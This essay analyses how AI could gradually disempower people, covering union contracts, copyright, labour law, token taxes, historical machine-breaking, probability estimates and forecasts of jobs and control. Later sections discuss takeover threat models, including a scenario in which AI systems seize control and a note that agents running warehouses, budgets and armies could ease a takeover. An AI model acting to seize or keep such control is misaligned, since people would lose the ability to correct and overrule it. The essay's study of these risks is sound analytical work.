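People who lose work or influence may resist, and unions, courts and governments can make it harder to replace them. In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios mostly leave this out. He says that losses in these scenarios never provoke a reaction that limits them, and that people appear as "relatively static onlookers". He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes AI harms that accumulate until society collapses.

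Even resistance too weak to stop the losses can limit them. In the example of losses that spread between the economy and politics, people lose all influence if each point lost in one system causes a one-point loss in the other. If resistance prevented a fifth of each knock-on loss, an initial 10-point loss in the economy would lead to total losses of only about 28 points there and 22 in politics.

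Jedlička expects strong resistance partly because many of the people AI displaces will be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. Public anger also depends on whom people blame, so a company that overhired and then attributes its layoffs to AI could provoke as much protest as one that really automated the jobs. But he concedes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

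### Union contracts

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, according to Rutgers. The contract that ended the strike made it less profitable for studios to replace writers. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists its main rules:

- A studio that gives a writer an unpublished AI-generated script must treat her as the first writer, so it can't pay her only a rewrite fee.
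- A studio must tell writers if material it gives them contains AI-generated text.
- Writers may use AI if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require them to.

The rule on rewrites affects costs most. If a first draft costs $100,000 and a rewrite $30,000, a studio without the rule could generate a draft with AI almost for free, pay a writer $30,000 to repair it and save nearly $70,000. With the rule, the studio owes her $100,000 whether she writes the first draft or rewrites the AI's. The rule protects the pay for each script but not the number of scripts studios order.

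In April 2026 the guild's members ratified a new contract with 90% in favour. It runs until May 2030, keeps the 2023 rules and requires studios to notify the guild in writing if they license scripts, or productions based on them, to train commercial AI systems. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, according to WGA. The studios did not commit to paying writers for this use, as Infobae's *Los guionistas de Hollywood ratificaron el contrato de cuatro años* (2026) points out.

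The Writers Guild's priority in 2026 was its health fund, which had been losing an average of $50 million a year, partly because fewer writers were working. John August, who helped lead the negotiations, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members ratify new contract with studios* (2026) that members' first reaction was relief at avoiding a strike "in the midst of this contraction". Strikes hurt studios by stopping production, so they hurt less when studios are already producing less. Whatever its cause, the contraction weakened the writers' bargaining position just as AI was getting better at their work.

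The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was expected to ask for a "Tilly tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. A producer who used a synthetic performer would have paid a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected the idea because their use of such performers was still hypothetical. By the time synthetic performers are common, the union may have fewer working members who could strike.

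By contrast, the contract that the actors ratified in June allows a synthetic performer to take a role that a union member could play, but only if this brings "significant additional value". The producer has to notify the union and bargain with it. If they can't agree, the union can ask an arbitrator to award damages, which can exceed what a human performer would have earned.

Suppose a role pays $50,000 and a synthetic performer costs $5,000. The Tilly tax would have cancelled the whole $45,000 saving. If an arbitrator would award $100,000 in damages, the producer still comes out ahead on average if the chance of losing is below 45%. Nobody knows that chance yet, because the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, considers this uncertainty itself a deterrent. The uncertainty will shrink after the first few rulings, which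 could favour either side.

Crabtree-Ireland also called collective bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI, according to Fortune (2026). That may be true in Hollywood, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and young people whom firms never hire have no contract to enforce.

### Copyright's human author

American copyright protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his program, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

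The harder cases involve people who work with AI. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that copyright requires a person to determine enough of a work's expressive elements. Typing prompts is not enough, but arranging or altering the output can be. Jason Allen, who made a picture with the image generator Midjourney and revised it in Photoshop, is challenging this approach in court. The government argues in *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026) that copyright doesn't cover the original Midjourney image. According to *Can Humans Claim Authorship Of AI-Assisted Artwork?* (Myers, 2026), the court had not ruled by late November.

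The rule makes studios cautious because they earn money from films and characters that others can't legally copy. Techdirt's *Disney Scraps Deepfake Dwayne Johnson After Lawyers Panic About The Public Domain* describes a plan to put an AI-generated likeness of the actor in a film. Johnson had approved, but Disney dropped the plan after its lawyers worried that the studio couldn't claim every part of a film that AI had partly generated. Techdirt attributes the decision purely to copyright, but the news report it quotes also mentions data security, and Gizmodo adds that Disney has to worry about a public backlash against AI.

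Netflix has advised its production partners to use AI-generated material only temporarily and keep it out of the finished work, according to IBC. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* reports that partners must also tell Netflix about any intended use. But a month before it published this advice, Netflix announced that it had used generative AI for visual effects in its series *The Eternaut*. The restriction is therefore a default that Netflix can set aside when it thinks the risk is small.

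Copyright's human-authorship requirement slows full automation more than it protects jobs. A studio that dismissed nine of its ten artists and had the tenth rework AI images could still hold the copyright to much of the result. The requirement matters only to clients who need to stop others from copying their images. Hammer Co. loses little if somebody copies the picture on its box, though it might lose customers who prefer human work and can tell the difference. Copyright is irrelevant to bookkeeping and most other office work.

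### Notice and human review

Labour law mostly delays replacement. The American WARN Act, for example, generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. Workers can use the time to look for other jobs, and unions or local officials can use it to bargain. But an employer who doesn't replace people when they leave doesn't have to give notice. Since young workers in occupations exposed to AI have lost ground mostly through reduced hiring, the notice rule misses much of the displacement that may already be happening.

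The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of software that selects, promotes or dismisses workers to design it so that a person can oversee and overrule it. Employers have to tell workers before using it. Like the Platform Work Directive, the act limits how employers may use software to manage workers but doesn't stop them from replacing workers with software.

The net cost of a legal duty to review AI decisions rises as the AI improves. When the purchasing manager's reviews cost Hammer Co. $20,000 a year and saved $18,000, a law requiring them would have cost the company $2,000 a year. If a better agent made only two mistakes a year, her reviews would save $3,600 and the law would cost $16,400. Companies would then have more reason to lobby against the law and a stronger argument that it was wasteful.

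A law also can't ensure that the reviewer pays attention, though regulators could check this with the measures of human oversight proposed at RAND.

### Deliberate friction

Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face researcher who warned about lost skills, argues in CBS News for "strategic friction", meaning fixed steps at which a person has to take part. These steps let the person notice problems and practice regularly. She wants both AI developers and the companies that use their systems to build in such steps, although technology companies usually try to make their products frictionless.

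Airlines already do something similar. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that constant autopilot use was eroding their skills. At Hammer Co., the purchasing manager could place one order in ten herself before seeing what the agent would choose. If each order took an hour of her time at $50, practising on 100 of the year's 1,000 orders would cost $5,000 a year. If she could then prevent a $200,000 loss each time the agent failed, the practice would pay for itself as long as such failures happened more than once in 40 years.

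The company pays the $5,000 every year, but the benefit may not appear for decades. A manager who needs to cut costs this quarter will probably cut the practice first. Airlines have stronger reasons to keep up their practice, because crashes are public and pilots need a licence.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes deliberate inefficiency for governments too. Politicians could not divert long-term planning budgets in a crisis, and people would have to deliberate on the most important decisions even if AI were faster. Sahoo also simulated weaker measures, such as formal ways to contest a machine's decision. With these measures, institutions still lost the ability to recover, but this took 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20.

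These dates depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly skills fade, so they are not a forecast. The weaker measures can still be useful, since people could use an extra ten or fifteen years to introduce stronger ones.

### Taxes on AI use

Irwin and colleagues propose taxing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. Providers usually bill customers by the token, and at a tax rate of 10% they would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 they charged. Because a provider could underreport its tokens, the cloud company that runs its model would check the count. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard rate based on typical use, and auditors would examine the system only as a last resort. Governments would collect the tax where customers use AI, so countries without data centres would receive revenue too.

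Such a tax would do little to keep people in their jobs. In the catalogue example, the agent was worth using if it succeeded at least 22.5% of the time. A 10% token tax on its $5 draft would raise that threshold only to 22.75%. Raising it to 50% would take a $55 tax on the draft, a rate of 1,100%.

Irwin and colleagues would also limit the tax to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. A chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt, so Hammer Co. would probably pay no tax on the agent that does its bookkeeping. The proposal is therefore better suited to replacing lost tax revenue than to slowing displacement, though the revenue could still support people who lose their jobs.

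The tax would be hard to collect in some cases, such as when a company runs a freely available model on its own computers and so buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues list this among the problems that still need research. They also consider that the countries leading in AI might block the tax. They want governments to pass it early, before falling wage income gives them less reason to look after their citizens.

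### What the machine breakers achieved

The Luddites, the best-known resisters of machines, had little lasting effect on their spread. In 1811 and 1812, these English textile workers smashed machines that threatened their trades, including power looms. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Power looms kept spreading, and hand-weavers' pay and conditions got worse. Irwin and colleagues date Engels' pause to 1790–1830 and attribute the weavers' losses to their lack of bargaining power.

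The Swing Riots had a different result. From 1830, farm labourers in southern and eastern England destroyed threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. The authorities hanged 19 people and transported almost 500 to Australia, but the machines did not return on their earlier scale for years, according to Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians Jedlička cites. They considered the riots the most effective machine-breaking of the nineteenth century.

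The riots of 1830 delayed mechanical threshing partly because the machines saved farmers very little. Labour was cheap in winter, and farmers paid the local taxes that supported unemployed labourers. If a machine saved a farmer £5 a year, a one-in-twenty chance each year that rioters would burn down his £100 barn cancelled the gain. Mechanical threshing did become normal later in the century, so the riots only delayed it. But a delay of twenty years could mean that a labourer who was 45 in 1830 never had to compete with the machines again.

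AI could save employers far more than threshing machines saved farmers. A firm that cuts the cost of a task from $100 to $30 can face considerable protest, bad publicity or regulation and still save money. Farm labourers also had leverage that workers displaced by AI might lose, because farmers still needed them for the harvest.

### Which brakes survive competition

In response to hopes that people will resist displacement, Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition puts those who hold back at a disadvantage, whether they are firms that keep their staff or armies that wait for human decisions. Kulveit told CBS News that people must avoid having to compete with machines at all, because they would probably lose.

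The reply is convincing against voluntary restraint, because a firm that adopts Mitchell's friction alone bears a cost that its rivals avoid. The practice will therefore last mainly where a regulator requires it of every firm or where failures are so expensive that the friction saves more than it costs.

Rules that bind a whole market hold up better. The writers' contract covers all the major studios, so none of them can undercut the others by ignoring it, though they can still lose viewers to online creators or to productions made elsewhere. European rules on human review apply to every employer in the EU, including foreign ones, but not to a factory abroad that exports hammers to Europe. If reviews made European hammers noticeably more expensive, European factories would press for an exemption.

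Copyright's human authorship rule has the best chance of surviving, because competition gives studios a reason to keep human authors. A studio that automated everything would make films more cheaply but couldn't stop rivals from copying them, and foreign studios would face the same problem when selling films in the United States. The rule protects only a few kinds of work, though, and Congress could change it if studios decided they would rather automate.

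Competition between countries is harder to limit, because no government can set rules for all of them. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge. Europe's welfare states may cushion workers better, and China's government may control companies' use of AI more tightly. He sees this as a reason to doubt a uniform, worldwide slide into disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that the country that automates fastest will put pressure on the rest.

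Trade competition puts limited pressure on countries to drop rules that protect human work. A company that falls too far behind goes bankrupt, but a country only grows more slowly. Several European countries have long holidays and strict labour laws and have stayed rich. The pressure is much stronger in war, since a state that loses may cease to exist. Rules that keep people in armies are therefore the least likely to last without a treaty that rivals can verify. These rules also matter most for political power, because human soldiers can refuse an order.

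## How likely the whole sequence is

The sequence has five steps: AI replaces most creative workers, AI replaces most other workers, wages fall, decisions pass to AI agents, and people permanently lose their political leverage. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives an estimate for the whole sequence, but the result depends heavily on how the steps affect one another.

### Multiplying the links

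If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%. They are probably not independent, because an agent good enough to run a purchasing department can probably also write advertisements and keep the accounts. If AI's abilities alone decided the outcome, the links would all hold or all fail together, and the whole sequence would have a 70% chance. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose very capable AI has a 70% chance of arriving, and each link is 90% likely to hold if it arrives and 23% likely if it doesn't. Each link still has about a 70% chance overall, but the whole sequence has about a 41% chance.

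A link can also make a later one less likely. If the loss of most jobs provoked enough resistance to cut the chance of the last link to 30%, and the other four each kept an independent 70% chance, the whole sequence would have about a 7% chance. Jedlička expects this kind of resistance.

The result also depends on the number of links. Someone who split each link in two and gave each new link a 70% chance would arrive at 3% for the same story. To avoid this, they would have to estimate the chance of each link assuming that the earlier links have already held. For example, falling wages may be much more likely if AI has already replaced most workers than they seem today.

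Such conditional estimates are hard to make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions. Conditional estimates also don't identify causes. Falling wages and delegated decisions may go together because capable AI leads to both, in which case protecting wages would not keep people making the decisions.

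Disempowerment is also more likely than the whole sequence, because people could lose control in other ways. If each of the four links after creative work had a 70% chance, there would be a 24% chance of all four happening, regardless of what happened to illustrators. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a route without any job losses, in which people transfer important authority to AI systems, their real influence erodes, and eventually they can't restore it. The paper treats each step as a claim that needs its own evidence, and gives no probability.

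### Forecasts of jobs and pay

Economists expect employment to change slowly even if AI improves quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* describes a survey, conducted from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks.

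Even if AI progressed rapidly by 2030, the median economist expected 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62.6% in 2025. About half of the fall would be due to AI. If most of today's workers left the labour force, the figure would be below 32%. The economists' 80% range for 2050 was 45.5% to 61%, which leaves roughly a 10% chance that the figure would be lower. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 1.4% chance of both rapid progress and a figure below 45.5%. They would probably give mass displacement a somewhat higher chance, since AI could reach the same level after 2030, and people who lose a job but keep looking for one still count as part of the labour force.

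The economists noted that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They added that power stations and data centres take years to build, and that human work would remain a bottleneck in some industries.

In October 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected American employment to be 1% above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5% below it in 2030 and 4% below it in 2035, according to the site's *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3% over a decade, so the two forecasts differ by about seven points in 2035. The hub's forecasters have also put labour's share of national income at 55.6% in 2035, down from 62.1%, but they expect the median wage to rise. On these forecasts, displacement begins without the fall in wages that the sequence depends on. Anyone can register and forecast on the site, and individual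 forecasts vary widely around the medians given here. One professional forecaster there expects mass unemployment by 2035.

The economist Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, thinks significant job losses are very likely over the next couple of decades but expects most of those affected to find new work. Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) describes a scenario he wrote with two colleagues in which about 3 million Americans, or 2% of the labour force, are out of work because of AI at any given time. He also warns that the job market so far has "very little predictive power" for the next five to 15 years, which makes the payroll figures weak evidence either for or against the sequence.

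People who build AI expect much larger changes. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, where the researchers work. The August 2026 surveys covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs. Most staff thought American unemployment would be above 12% in 2030, while most workers expected about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*.

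In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Economists, unlike both groups, expect modest job losses even with extremely capable AI, so much of the dispute is about how closely employment follows AI's abilities.

Anthropic's staff use the newest models, including unreleased ones, so they have better information about what AI can do. That doesn't make them experts on unemployment, and people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to take a job at an AI company. Anthropic is also a mixed example of AI displacing workers, because 95% of them expected it to have more staff within a year.

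### Forecasts of human control

In *AI is not just technology*, the columnist Paul Budde writes that more than half of experts believe AI will guide or control most human decisions. He cites *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, but omits the word "influence". According to the centre's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, the question was how far AI would "influence, guide or control" people's daily activities and choices.

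Of the respondents, 82% expected AI to play a much larger role within ten years. Asked how much of human activity and decisions AI would influence once it played that role, 19% chose "nearly all" and 37% chose "most", a total of 56%. This doesn't show how many experts expect people to lose control, because AI can influence a decision without controlling it, as a map application influences a driver who ignores its route. Someone who expected AI to influence every decision and control none could have chosen "nearly all".

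The sample is also weak. The centre, which calls the canvass non-scientific, invited more than 4,000 people, and 386 answered at least one question between 26 December 2025 and 12 February 2026. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether most people would be happy with AI's influence, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32% the reverse and 33% equal amounts.

The respondents' essays are closer to the idea of gradual disempowerment than the 56% figure is. Janna Anderson, who co-wrote the report, said the experts worried less about a single catastrophe than about a "cumulative reallocation of human agency" that people would find ever harder to notice or contest. However, the essay question was about vulnerabilities and coping strategies, which invited answers about what might go wrong.

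Other experts have been less worried. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) describes a survey of 119 academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany and the Netherlands, and 1,110 members of the German public. The researchers thought a total loss of human control within ten years was highly unlikely, while the public thought such outcomes were likely and feared them. The answers date from early 2023, when AI agents could do very little, so the survey is a poor guide to what researchers think now.

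The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, 58% of the experts said AI would make Americans better at making difficult decisions over the next 20 years, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Among the public, 37% agreed and 39% expected people to get worse. The experts could be right even if people grow more dependent on AI, because a person who decides well with an AI adviser may still decide badly without one.

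In May and June, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these median answers from experts:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures cover only deaths, though newspapers and campaigners often treat such numbers as the overall risk from AI. A world where everyone lived comfortably but nobody could overrule the machines would not count as a catastrophe, so the figures can't be used as estimates of disempowerment.

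The panel's question about democracy is more relevant to the loss of political leverage. Eight of the world's ten largest economies are democracies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight would become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected roughly no change. Authoritarian governments can still depend on their people's work, and AI could help a ruler without replacing anyone's job, so the forecast also includes shifts to authoritarianism that fall outside the sequence.

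### Default course or normal technology

Kulveit and colleagues say disempowerment could follow from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives", a phrase Jedlička quotes. They think the process will continue unless people organise to stop it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society as electricity and the internet did, but to remain a tool people can control. They distinguish inventing a method from building products on it and from using those products. Laboratories can speed up invention, but use depends on how quickly organisations change their habits, rules and equipment. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after the first central power station opened, partly because factories had to redesign their buildings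 around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay of decades for AI, and they expect more and more people to spend their work instructing and supervising it.

Adoption is still limited enough to fit their account. *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* (McCrory, 2026) reports that one in five American companies uses AI in at least one part of its business, rising to two in five in the information sector. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School told the Harvard Gazette that only about a third of firms' AI experiments succeed. Experts can also be reluctant to help automate their own work. In interviews at 58 American companies that buy Anthropic's products, one person compared building an AI system to do their own job to digging their own grave, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026).

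An economy can change faster than its existing firms do, because new firms can start without the old habits. Six AI-based startups in the same interviews estimated that without AI they would need four times as many employees on average. A Metaculus forecaster expects such companies to take several years to displace older ones. He compares this to photographic film processing, where the number of workers fell by half between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had already made the work nearly obsolete.

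Slow adoption also protects human control less than it protects jobs. Gradual disempowerment is slow too, so several decades of delay would fit either account. Narayanan and Kapoor's account differs in requiring humans to keep supervising agents, but firms gain less from human checks as agents become more reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about the next few years in most industries. Their case is weaker for software, where experienced users already let agents take more of their actions without approval.

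### Whether a sudden change would come first

Some researchers think AI is improving too fast for displacement to be gradual. The panel's experts gave a median forecast of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, with a 25% chance by 2039. They defined it as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals at almost all desk work for no more than five times the cost. Their median forecast would leave decades for displacement to unfold, but it may be too cautious. In spring 2026 they predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. By 8 May a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

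Faster AI progress could speed up the sequence but also make it less likely to run to the end. Constitutions, courts and voting habits change slowly, so if AI took most office jobs within three years, people would lose their pay while they still had most of their political leverage. They would also know why they had lost their jobs, unlike graduates who never hear back from an employer. The experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030, which suggests they expect governments to react.

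A sudden takeover could also end the gradual process before it finished. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes AI greatly speeding up progress by automating AI research. In one of its two endings, this leads to AI systems seizing control within a few years. If events like this had a 2% chance each year, the chance of none in 20 years would be 67%, and a 17% chance of the full gradual sequence would drop to 11%. The total chance of losing control, suddenly or gradually, would still be higher than 17%. Displacement could also make a takeover easier, since agents that run warehouses, budgets and armies already have much of what a takeover would need.

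The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a path that is gradual at first and sudden at the end. As Jedlička summarises it, AI causes many moderate harms at once, including manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic instability and violations of rights, which together weaken society until a sequence of shocks brings about an irreversible collapse. For example, a banking panic might have a 1% chance of turning into a general breakdown while people trust official information, and a 10% chance once fake videos of collapsing banks are common. The higher risk could last for years without any visible change in society.

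Kasirzadeh's account and the one by Kulveit and colleagues lead to different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes extinction, in which no humans are left; irreversible collapse, in which some people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation; and permanent disempowerment, in which people may be alive and prosperous but powerless. A decade of stability and growth would count against Kasirzadeh's account, because it would suggest that society was absorbing the harms. It would be compatible with gradual disempowerment, in which institutions may run smoothly. Evidence for one outcome is therefore not necessarily evidence for another. Adding up the probabilities would also count some futures twice, because a collapse could leave the survivors without power.

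### Whether the stages come in order

The sequence puts creative work first, other work second and decisions last. Creative freelancers lost work early, but so did other people with similar contracts. Nine of the 58 companies in the interviews had cut outside contractors, including programmers, customer service staff, lawyers and administrators. One financial firm had dropped well over a hundred contractors abroad. Only two companies had eliminated a job completely and put someone out of work, though about two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI.

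The researchers think contractors lost work first because somebody had already described their tasks precisely enough to hand them to an outsider, which also makes them easy to hand to AI. The type of contract therefore seems to be a better predictor of who loses work than whether the work is creative. The sample was not random, and companies that buy AI from Anthropic probably adopt it faster than most.

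Some decisions, such as setting ride-hailing fares and recommending songs, had already passed to software. Some of the 58 companies now also use AI to measure their employees' work. At one of them, a department head checks every morning how much each person did per hour. So a company can hire less and hand parts of management to AI at the same time.

People could also lose political influence before they lose jobs. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe seven ways AI can damage democratic institutions and argue that all seven are already visible to some degree. None requires AI to replace human labour fully. Suppose an agency can read 2,000 public comments on a proposed rule. If AI helps 50,000 people write long, well-argued comments, officials can no longer read them all or tell who cares deeply from who just clicked a button.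 The public then has less influence, even if every comment is honest.

Creative work, other work and decision-making are therefore changing at the same time, but at different speeds. Most employees still have their jobs, and people still make most important decisions, so the changes could still finish in the predicted order. But a government that waited for mass unemployment before protecting human decision-making would probably act too late, because officials and companies could already have handed many decisions to AI agents.
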